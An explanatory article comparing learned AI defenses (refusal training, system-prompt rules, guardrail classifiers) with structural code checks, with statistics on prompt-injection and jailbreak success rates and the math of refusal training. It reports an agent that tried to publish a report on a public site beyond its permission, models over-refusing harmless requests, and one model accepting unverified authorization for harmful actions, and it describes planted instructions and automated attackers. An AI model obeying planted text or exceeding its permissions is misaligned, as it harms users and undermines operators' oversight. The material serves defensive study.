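# Refusal Training, System-Prompt Instructions and Guardrail Classifiers as Probabilistic Defenses

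## Three learned defenses for AI agents, and how they differ from structural ones

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools that let it read files, browse the web, run commands or send messages over several steps. Developers rely on three methods to keep agents from doing harm. They train the model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. They write safety rules into the system prompt, the instructions that the operator (whoever deploys the agent) puts at the start of the model's input. They also run a guardrail classifier, a separate model that scores inputs or outputs, and block anything that scores above a threshold.

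Refusal training, system-prompt instructions and guardrail classifiers are learned defenses, meaning that a trained model computes the decision from text or from its internal state. They make a bad outcome less likely but don't rule it out, and their decisions can change when the same request is worded differently. A structural defense, such as a permission check, is ordinary code that runs outside the model.

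### One sequence for everything

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of them, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Let *c* stand for the context, meaning everything in the input. The probability of a whole reply with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is then

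P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

A language model samples refusals from the same probability distribution as its other replies. After a harmful request, a well-trained model gives a large share of the probability to refusals and the rest to replies that comply. The probability of each token in a reply depends on the context *c*, so a change anywhere in the context can change how likely the model is to refuse.

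An agent's context contains the system prompt, then the user's message, then any documents and tool results the agent picks up as it works. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, point out that ordinary programs have separate channels for different inputs, while an agent holds them all in one memory with text separators in between. These separators are tokens, like the text they separate. Training can teach a model to give more weight to text after a "system" marker, but nothing in the computation forces the model to do so.

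Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is data, which the database engine never executes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs may never have an equivalent, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions.

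An agent runs the model in a loop. The model produces a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a tool and its parameters. Software outside the model parses the text, runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer instead of another call. Wang and colleagues count six steps in this cycle. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) counts eight because it adds planning and reflection, though simple agents skip both. The model only produces text, and separate software carries out the action, such as sending an email, so other code can act between the two.

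### An office agent and a customer file

Suppose a firm gives its staff an agent that can search company files and send email, and an employee asks it to send the customer file to an outside address. Several defenses could stop the request.

One of the operator's rules, already in the context, forbids sending customer data to outsiders. This makes the model more likely to refuse or ask a question and less likely to call a tool. Microsoft (2025), describing its own products, classes system prompts as a probabilistic mitigation for this reason. However, the rule is in the same text sequence as the request. If the employee adds that the recipient is the firm's auditor, the outcome depends on whether the model treats an auditor as an outsider.

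An input classifier may score the employee's message before it reaches the model, and the software blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Little in this message looks alarming, since people routinely send files to outside addresses.

The next defense is the model's refusal training, which has changed its weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that it is likely to refuse harmful requests. Whether this request is harmful depends on facts that the text may not contain. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this is true of agents in general, because the harm of an action lies in the gap between the authority it exercises and the authority the user granted, and the model's input doesn't show that gap. Their claim is a little too strong for the office case, where the operator has written part of the authority into the system prompt,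 though the model still has to apply it correctly.

If the agent still produces a tool call, an output classifier can check it before the email tool runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier in the company's coding agent. It evaluates proposed actions using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations, which might sway it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case close to the office example. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

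Last, a few lines of code in the email tool can take the recipient's address from the tool call, compare its domain with a list of approved domains, and stop the message if nothing matches. The check doesn't use the employee's reasons, tone or job title, so rewording the request can't get the file to an address outside the approved domains.

The check has faults too. It blocks the real auditor until somebody adds the auditor's domain, it lets the file go to the wrong colleague inside the firm, and it doesn't help if the agent also has a browser and can paste the file into a web form. A structural guarantee covers only the route that the code guards. After an outside researcher reported that a model's output could leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft closed that route in code, then looked for variants and closed others, including certain untrusted links. A more drastic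 approach is to remove whole capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode, which disables some tools outright and limits browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

### Where the line falls

A defense is learned if its decision depends on a trained model's reading of the text, and structural if ordinary code decides. The developer Simon Willison (2026) drew much the same distinction when discussing Lockdown Mode, calling it crucial that its mechanisms "are not evaluated by AI systems".

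Other authors make nearly the same distinction using different terms. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, separate intrinsic guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from external ones, which limit what the agent can do. They count classifiers as intrinsic, even though a classifier usually runs as a separate program. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compares safety training and prompt rules to asking a computer user to follow a security policy that the operating system does not enforce.

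Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defenses from deterministic ones and attributes the first kind to randomness in the system, such as the random sampling of tokens. Randomness is only part of the explanation. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold can return the same verdict on the same text every time, but it is still a learned defense because nobody can say in advance what verdict it will return on untried wording. The relevant probability is its failure rate, meaning how often it lets through what it should stop, for a stated set of inputs and number of attempts. Turning off random sampling does not bring that rate to zero.

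A keyword filter counts as structural because it is fixed code with no model in it, yet a change of wording can defeat it. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. The filter reliably blocks particular strings of characters, but the operator cares about what the message means. The address check avoids this mismatch because the address in the tool call determines where the file goes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues draw a useful boundary between meaning that a rule can always decide and meaning that it cannot. Whether rewording can defeat a structural defense therefore depends on whether the code examines free text or the parameter that controls the action.

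The other awkward case is a permission policy that a model writes and code enforces. For example, a model might read the employee's request and draft a rule that the agent may send email only to the auditor's domain during this task. Code then checks each email against the rule, and nothing in the files the agent opens later can loosen it. But the employee's wording shaped the rule, and an outsider's document could have shaped it too if the model had opened that document before drafting.

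Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents. They classify how a system derives its policy separately from how it enforces it. It seems right to apply the test to each step separately. Five of the 21 systems predict the policy from the user's query or other context, and three of those five then enforce it without AI. Michael and Roesner do not call a system "deterministic" if an LLM writes its enforcement code, partly because hostile text may reach that LLM.

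Commercial products mix learned and structural defenses, and their labels can mislead. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules let harmless actions such as file reads through, and riskier actions go to a classifier. A fixed rule can also weaken protection. Anthropic sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because it would let commands skip the classifier. The product also has "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. The prohibition is absolute, but it is still a learned defense because a trained model has to recognize which actions fall under it.

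### Who wants the harm

The customer file can leave the firm for different reasons. An employee leaving for a competitor may want it, or an honest employee may ask for a summary of a supplier's document in which someone has planted text telling the agent to forward the file. The planted text is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an agent treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly defines the term as instructions in external content meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Some authors, including Microsoft, also use the term "direct" prompt injection when the attacker is the user, and call the planted kind "indirect".

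A learned defense has to detect different things in the two cases. With a malicious user, it has to detect that the request is harmful. Planted text may request something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, so the defense has to detect that the request comes from the wrong source. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the usual order of authority as developer, operator, user and, at the bottom, the environment, which includes web pages and tool results. Chu writes that most agents in effect treat the environment as highly trusted.

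The address check returns the same result in both cases. Permissions copied from the user work less well, because if an employee may email outsiders, so may the agent, whatever text is steering it. David C relays a simple remedy from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an LLM processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

Agents sometimes take dangerous actions when nobody intends harm, as in the attempt to publish the report on a public site. Anthropic lists two such causes, overeager behavior and honest mistakes, alongside prompt injection. It tuned its classifier mainly to those two because it had examples of both from internal testing.

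### The cost of blocking too much

A defense that blocked everything would have a failure rate of zero, so that rate means little by itself. The opposite error is false refusal, which means blocking or declining a harmless request. Learned defenses make this error when harmless text resembles dangerous text. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes *NotInject*, a test set that measures how often a detector blocks harmless prompts containing words typical of injection attacks. Structural defenses also block some harmless requests.

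Learned defenses usually trade off blocking harmless actions against missing dangerous ones. The fast first stage of auto mode's classifier, on its own, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When Anthropic added a slower second stage to re-examine the actions the first had flagged, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real incidents, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but both changes are in the expected direction because the second stage can only release flagged actions.

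### How surveys sort the defenses

Most surveys sort defenses by where they act. For chat models, the defenses listed are all learned. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), which covers attempts to get past a model's refusals, divides them into prompt-level, model-level and detection-based defenses. Defenses for agents can also act at the point where a tool runs, so Wang and colleagues, drawing on 78 papers about attacks and defenses, use text, model and execution levels. Chu sorts 15 classes of defense into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance.

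A defense's location doesn't settle whether it is learned, since the monitor at the execution level may be a language model. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore records technique and predictability separately. Its six techniques are detection, prompt engineering, fine-tuning, system design, runtime checking and policy enforcement. It classifies every framework under the first three as probabilistic, and those three correspond fairly well to classifiers, system prompts and training.

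*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares defenses that sit outside the model and concludes that the field has learned "that the gate must not be a model". This is a fair description of research prototypes, but commercial products have adopted model-based gates. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents often leave users to choose between frequent approval prompts and an LLM reviewer. That August, Anthropic made its model-based gate the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

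## What framing is and how to measure its effect

Framing is everything about a request except the task itself: its wording, tone, format and stated purpose, and the channel through which it reaches the agent. Two requests have the same task if carrying them out means taking the same action with the same parameters. In the office example, the task is to email the customer file to a particular outside address. An employee can ask for that curtly or politely, in a sentence or a bulleted list, with or without mentioning an audit. A stranger can ask for it in a document that the agent opens.

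A learned defense may answer these requests differently, and whether that is a fault depends on what changed.

### Which changes should matter

Paraphrasing or reformatting a prompt should never change how a defense treats it. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024), which introduces an index of how strongly a model's responses depend on the phrasing of a prompt, calls such changes "intent-preserving". When one of them reverses a guardrail classifier's verdict, the result is a label flip, and at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. *POSIX* also found that the documents announcing the most common models often contained no analysis of sensitivity to phrasing.

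Social cues include politeness, deference, impatience and urgency. They reveal something about the sender's mood or rank but almost nothing about whether the agent may send a file outside the firm. Real urgency could be a good reason to do one permitted task before another, but it doesn't make a forbidden task permitted. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) found that models do react to these cues in Korean requests.

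Claims about purpose or authority are harder. If the recipient really is the firm's auditor, sending the file may be perfectly proper, so a true statement of purpose can change the correct decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national defenses against biological threats, where the answer could help a teacher or an attacker. How much weight an unverified claim deserves follows from Bayes' rule:

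odds of honesty after the claim = odds before × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | dishonest)

Suppose half of the honest employees who send files to an auditor mention the audit. If dishonest employees mention one equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim carries no information. Once dishonest employees learn that mentioning an audit works, all of them will do it, so the ratio falls to one half and the claim becomes weak evidence against the sender. A claim deserves weight only to the extent that it is hard to fake, so a signed approval or an entry in a register of auditors is stronger evidence than a sentence in a chat window. An unsupported claim can still justify a different response, such as asking a manager to confirm, and it can be enough when a false claim would do little harm.

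Current models tend to give such claims too much weight. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions in which one model probes another in simulated situations. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable authorization for harmful actions more readily than Claude Opus 5 and about as readily as the older Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the increase worrying.

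The correct decision should often change with the channel, even when the words are identical. "Forward this file to the following address" may be a proper instruction when an employee types it, but it is a prompt injection when it appears in a supplier's document, so a defense should not treat the two cases alike. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack arrived directly in the chat and failed more often when it came through tools or external content. Differences between the attacks may explain part of that gap.

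Anyone testing sensitivity to framing must therefore first decide the correct response to each version of a request. Counting every changed decision as an error would penalize an agent for following an instruction from its user but ignoring the same instruction on a web page.

### One wording, the average and the worst case

Let *x* be one exact input, including the full context, for a task that a defense should stop, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the defense fails on a single attempt with that input. Apart from small numerical noise, *p*(*x*) is either 0 or 1 for a classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold, but it can be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a model that samples its replies.

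The same task has a great many wordings. If wording *x* makes up a share *w*(*x*) of the requests, the average failure rate is

*p̄* = Σ *w*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

and the worst case is the largest *p*(*x*) for any wording of the task.

The average failure rate depends on who is writing, because employees who ask for something improper without realizing it will use a different mix of wordings than a thief who has studied the agent. The worst-case failure rate doesn't depend on the mix, but testers can't compute it because they can't try every wording. They search for wordings that make the defense fail often, and the highest failure rate they find is a lower bound on the true worst case. A better search can only raise that bound.

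Results vary from one attempt to the next for two reasons: the model samples at random, and some wordings are worse than others. A standard identity in statistics separates these. Score each attempt as 1 if the defense fails and 0 if it holds, and draw a fresh wording each time. The variance of the score is then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)) + variance of *p*(*x*)

The average of *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)) measures the variance from random sampling on an identical input, and the variance of *p*(*x*) measures differences between wordings. The total variance on the left-hand side depends only on the average failure rate, so two defenses with the same average have the same total variance, even if one varies mostly through random sampling and the other mostly between wordings.

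### Two defenses that both fail 1% of the time

Suppose defense A fails 1% of the time on every wording, while defense B always fails on 1% of wordings and never on the rest.

| Test | Chance of at least one failure, A | Chance of at least one failure, B |
|---|---|---|
| One random wording, tried once | 1% | 1% |
| One random wording, tried 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| 100 independently drawn wordings, each tried once | 63% | 63% |
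| The worst wording, tried once | 1% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. Each attempt against A has an independent 1% chance of success, whether or not the wording changes. Repeating a wording against B gives the same result every time, but a hundred new wordings give a hundred separate chances of finding one that gets through.

More generally, *k* attempts with one randomly chosen wording succeed at least once with probability 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*(*x*))ᵏ over wordings. With *k* independently drawn wordings, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ᵏ. The first probability is never larger than the second, so repeating one wording is at best as effective as rephrasing. The gap between them reflects how much the success rate varies across wordings.

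Most safety testers try each wording once and publish the average failure rate. This can't distinguish A from B, however large the test is. A million wordings tried once each would produce about 10,000 failures under either defense, with the same random variation. To tell the defenses apart, the tester has to try some wordings at least twice. The chance that two attempts at the same wording both fail is the average of *p*(*x*)², which is 0.01% for A and 1% for B.

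An operator would repair the two defenses differently. An attacker who finds a message that works against B can reuse it indefinitely and share it, but an operator who finds it can block it. A has no bad wordings to block, so the operator would do better to limit the number of attempts. The defenses also differ in how many agents fail at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes it. If all those agents received identical inputs, about ten would obey under A, while under B there is a 99% chance that none would and a 1% chance that all thousand would. In real inboxes, different text surrounds the email, so the inputs vary and the difference between A and B is smaller.

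The distinction also affects how much a tester learns from a given number of attempts. With *m* wordings tried *r* times each, the estimated average has a variance of

(variance of *p*(*x*)) / *m* + (average of *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))) / (*m* × *r*)

Suppose a tester tries each of 100 wordings 100 times, for 10,000 attempts in all. The standard error is 0.1 percentage points for A and 1 percentage point for B. The error for B is as large as it would be with one attempt per wording, because only adding more wordings reduces it. There is also a 37% chance that the test finds no failures for B.

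Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that when red teams, the testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf, report more successful attacks, they may be repeating the same attack. In the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack.

### Trying the same prompt again

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept each request fixed and varied only the sampling, which depends on two settings. The higher the temperature, the more often the software picks a token other than the most probable one, and at temperature 0 it never does. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so different seeds give different draws.

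Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, each responded to 876 harmful requests with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipped at a given temperature if a model's five responses did not all get the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

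These rates count a change from a flat refusal to a hedged partial answer as a flip, and also a change in the safe direction, so they are not failure rates. When Larsen pooled all twenty answers to each request, 24.9% of requests had at least one flip, but only 11.4% did when partial answers were treated as refusals. The share of fully compliant answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that random sampling at that setting made some answers too incoherent to be useful.

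The software makes no random choice at temperature 0, so Larsen attributes the flips there mainly to tiny rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests together. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama 3.1. The labeling model also added noise. Of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers, 9 received mixed labels. Some of the 7.8% therefore comes from the measurement, though Larsen could not work out how much for all four models.

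The failures were concentrated, which is closer to B than to A. Of the 3,504 combinations of a model and a request, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once. For those 454, the median expected number of tries before the model complied was two. The other 87% produced no full compliance in twenty answers, though twenty answers are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. Topic explains part of the pattern. For Llama 3.1, Larsen classed 89% of the requests about copyrighted material as unstable but none of the fifteen about self-harm. A model is more likely to answer inconsistently when the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

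Sampling variation also limits what a single test can show. On Llama 3.1, one answer matched the majority label across five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends taking more samples as the temperature rises. A low temperature makes a test easier to repeat because it reduces this variation, but rewording the request can still change the result.

Experiments on prompt injection point more toward A. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, made a tool call that an attacker had planted. At least one attempt succeeded in 86.1% of cases after three tries and 99.6% after ten. The three-try figure is about what independent attempts with a 48% chance each would produce. When the attacker resent one prompt unchanged, at least one of ten tries succeeded in 93.6% of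 cases. Under a pure B pattern, that rate would have stayed near 48%, so most of the randomness in these models lay in the sampling. The resending result is quite uncertain, with an interval of 82.2% to 98.9%. With failure rates this high, the difference between A and B matters little to the operator.

### Published failure rates by number of attempts

Developers now often publish failure rates for different numbers of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses developers' own figures to plot how often prompt injections succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate fell over time but stayed relatively high. An update to the 2025 edition put it at about half.

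Anthropic's September 2026 figures are much lower. They come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models in public competitions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The numbers in parentheses below are calculated from the one-attempt rate, assuming every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

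| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | – | 63% (99%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% (5.8%) | 6.5% (8.6%) | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% (3.9%) | 4.8% (5.8%) | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% (1.0%) | 1.0% (1.5%) | – |

The tests differ, so Opus 4.5 is not directly comparable with the other three. In each row, the measured rate falls below the rate expected if attempts were independent as the number of attempts grows, although rounding makes this comparison shaky for Fable 5.1. The gap is very large for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others, so further attempts achieve less once the easy ones have been broken. Extrapolating from the one-attempt rate as if attempts were independent would have overstated the risk from a persistent attacker here,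 though by far less than taking 4.7% as that risk would have understated it.

Other developers' models did worse on the newer benchmark. The strongest of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but it left out older models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

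Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, takes these results as a sign that prompt injection is close to solved in practice, but cautions that attackers adapt and that 0.1% is very different from zero. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a thousand attempts succeeds, and a thousand attempts is not many for an agent that reads web pages all day.

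Testing with a fixed collection of attacks measures the average success rate over that collection but reveals little about the worst case. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but 27 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios. This attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. The large increase came from the wording of the attacks, so an average failure rate means little without a description of who wrote them.

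Anthropic repeated the tests with probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts. With or without the probes, the attacker broke all 40 scenarios at least once within 200 attempts. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since a real attacker wouldn't know the exact setting and would risk detection by trying so often. The figures are also for a combined system, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when a classifier detects certain cybersecurity content.

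Attack success also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

A result of zero failures needs the same care. In Anthropic's test of browsing, Fable 5.1 with auto mode let no attack through in 110 environments, down from 10 without safeguards. If the 110 were a random sample of the environments the agent will meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test in the same environments would not lower that limit much if failures depend on the environment, as they do under B.

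### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, putting each question in 12 differently worded templates. It scored the answers with rigid rules, such as looking for an answer in an exact format or comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. It also had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

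The marking method greatly affected how much accuracy varied across templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid rules, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a model as the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Gemma 2 had been giving correct answers in forms that the rules did not cover. On mathematics problems, where the rules counted equivalent expressions as equal, their results were almost as stable as the judge's.

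Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to phrasing may be more an artifact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their argument is persuasive for benchmark scores, and it partly applies to refusals, which also need interpreting. In Larsen's study, two judging models both labeled the answers of two tested models, and they agreed on 89.1% of the labels. Keeping only the answers on which they agreed cut the pooled flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against attributing the whole reduction to judging error, because the discarded answers include borderline ones on which the model may really have been inconsistent. Even so, a safety study that relies on a single judge probably overstates how often decisions flip.

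The objection is much weaker when nobody needs to interpret the output. A guardrail classifier either blocks a message or lets it pass, and software can check whether an agent called the email tool and with which address. Deciding whether the action was harmful may still require judgment, but lenient or strict grading doesn't cause a difference between two recorded actions.

Hua and colleagues mainly report average accuracy over a whole set of questions, which is also not what a safety decision requires, because the average can hold steady while individual answers change in both directions. People marked Gemma 2's answers to a sample of 50 of the science questions, and the model answered 14% of them correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. Across all six sets, the share was 27%. Such changes can cancel out in an exam score, but an office agent that wrongly refuses one request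 and wrongly sends the customer file in response to another has made two mistakes that don't offset each other.

Their 12 templates varied phrasing and format on questions with known answers. They did not test urgency, claims of authority or text planted in a document, and no one searched for the most damaging template. The results are therefore evidence about average behavior under ordinary rewording, but only weak evidence about the worst case.

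Some of the 27% may not come from wording. Hua and colleagues always had the models take the most probable token, but Larsen's results at temperature 0 show that answers can change under that setting even when the input doesn't. Running each template several times would show how much of the variation remains when the wording stays fixed.

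## Training a model to refuse

How often a model fails on a particular wording depends mostly on how its developer trained it. A model pretrained on ordinary text will answer many harmful requests, so developers add refusal training. Since 2022 they have revised their methods several times, partly to make the model's decisions depend less on how a request looks.

### Learning from human comparisons

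Most refusal training builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The developer first fine-tunes the pretrained model on examples of good replies.

The starting model then writes two replies to the same input, and a person marks the better one. If the input is a harmful request and one reply is a refusal, the person will usually pick the refusal. From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which takes an input *x* and a reply *y* and returns a single number, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*). A common assumption about how rewards relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

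P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂ | *x*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))]

The probability that people choose a reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose each reply half the time, and if they differ by 2.2, people choose the reply with the higher reward 90% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

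Finally, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's weights to increase

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P_new(*y* | *x*) / P_old(*y* | *x*)) over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the new model drifts from the old one. β controls how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the new model could also end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

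Rafailov and colleagues' method trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum, so the arithmetic below applies to both methods.

### How a reward becomes a refusal rate

The objective has a known solution. For each input, the best possible new model is

P_new(*y* | *x*) = P_old(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Newer methods such as *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still start from this result. Training of this kind reweights replies that the starting model could already give.

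Suppose, for simplicity, that all refusals of a request earn one reward and all complying replies earn another. Dividing the total probability of refusing by the total probability of complying removes *Z*(*x*):

odds of refusal after training = odds before × exp(reward gap / β)

If the starting model refuses a harmful request half the time and the reward for refusing is 6β higher than for complying, training raises the odds of refusal to e⁶, or about 403 to 1, and the model refuses about 99.75% of the time. If the same request is worded in an unfamiliar way and the reward difference is only 1β, the odds are e, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model refuses 73% of the time. The failure rate rises from about 0.25% to 27%, although the reward model still scores refusal higher in both cases.

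The refusal rate also depends on the starting model. If that model complied with some wording 99% of the time, a reward gap of 6β would raise refusals to only about 80%. Halving β would help, because gaps of 6β and 1β would become 12 and 2 times the new β. For a model that initially refused half the time, those gaps would then raise refusals to 99.9994% and 88%. But a smaller β also amplifies every mistake in the reward model. If the starting model could give a reply, no finite reward can reduce that reply's probability to zero, and proofs about the limits of reweighting start from this fact.

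These figures illustrate the formula and don't predict any real model's behavior. The formula gives the optimum for each input separately, while a real model uses one set of weights for all inputs and may not reach the optimum on any of them.

### Written principles and AI feedback

RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons, too many for anyone to read and summarize. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to replace the comparisons about harm with roughly ten written principles, called a constitution.

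A model trained only to be helpful answers a set of harmful prompts, often badly. The developer asks it to criticize its answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, and repeats this several times. The developer then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the final versions. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and an AI model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer uses these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, to train a preference model, which has the same role as the reward model in ordinary RLHF. The formula for the optimum therefore still applies, although the rewards come from a different source.

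In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues therefore wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests but always engages and explains why.

When crowdworkers compared the models in open-ended conversations, those trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained with human feedback. The crowdworkers' instructions were to prefer the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless, which favored the new method's style. The comparison also measured average harmfulness, not how sensitive the models were to wording.

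### Reasoning over a written policy

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training data, but the model isn't trained on the text of the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that the model therefore has to infer the intended behavior from examples, which leads to poor decision boundaries. Another problem is that ordinary chat models have to answer immediately, without first reasoning through borderline cases.

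OpenAI's remedy was to teach the safety policy itself to models that reason in writing before they answer. The method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. For each training prompt, OpenAI puts the relevant policy into the system prompt and records the model's reasoning and reply. It then deletes the policy from the input, discards poor examples, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. This teaches the model to recall the policy and reason about it without being given the text. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

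*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a variant in which a stronger reasoning model, the teacher, writes the training examples for a weaker one. Larger teachers behaved more safely on the training data.

A model that reasons about what a request is actually asking for should depend less on its wording. OpenAI reported that its model o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing malicious prompts designed to get past safeguards, and also at answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Improving one of these usually worsens the other, so an improvement in both is evidence that o1 better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, though the models differed in much more than their safety training. OpenAI also reported that o1 generalized well to situations unlike those in training.

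OpenAI also trained its next model, o3, to reason over its policies, but its decisions could still depend on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that o3 fully answered one technical question and flatly refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for exactly the same information. The published excerpts of o3's reasoning discuss the policy for the refused version and treat the other as a calculation.

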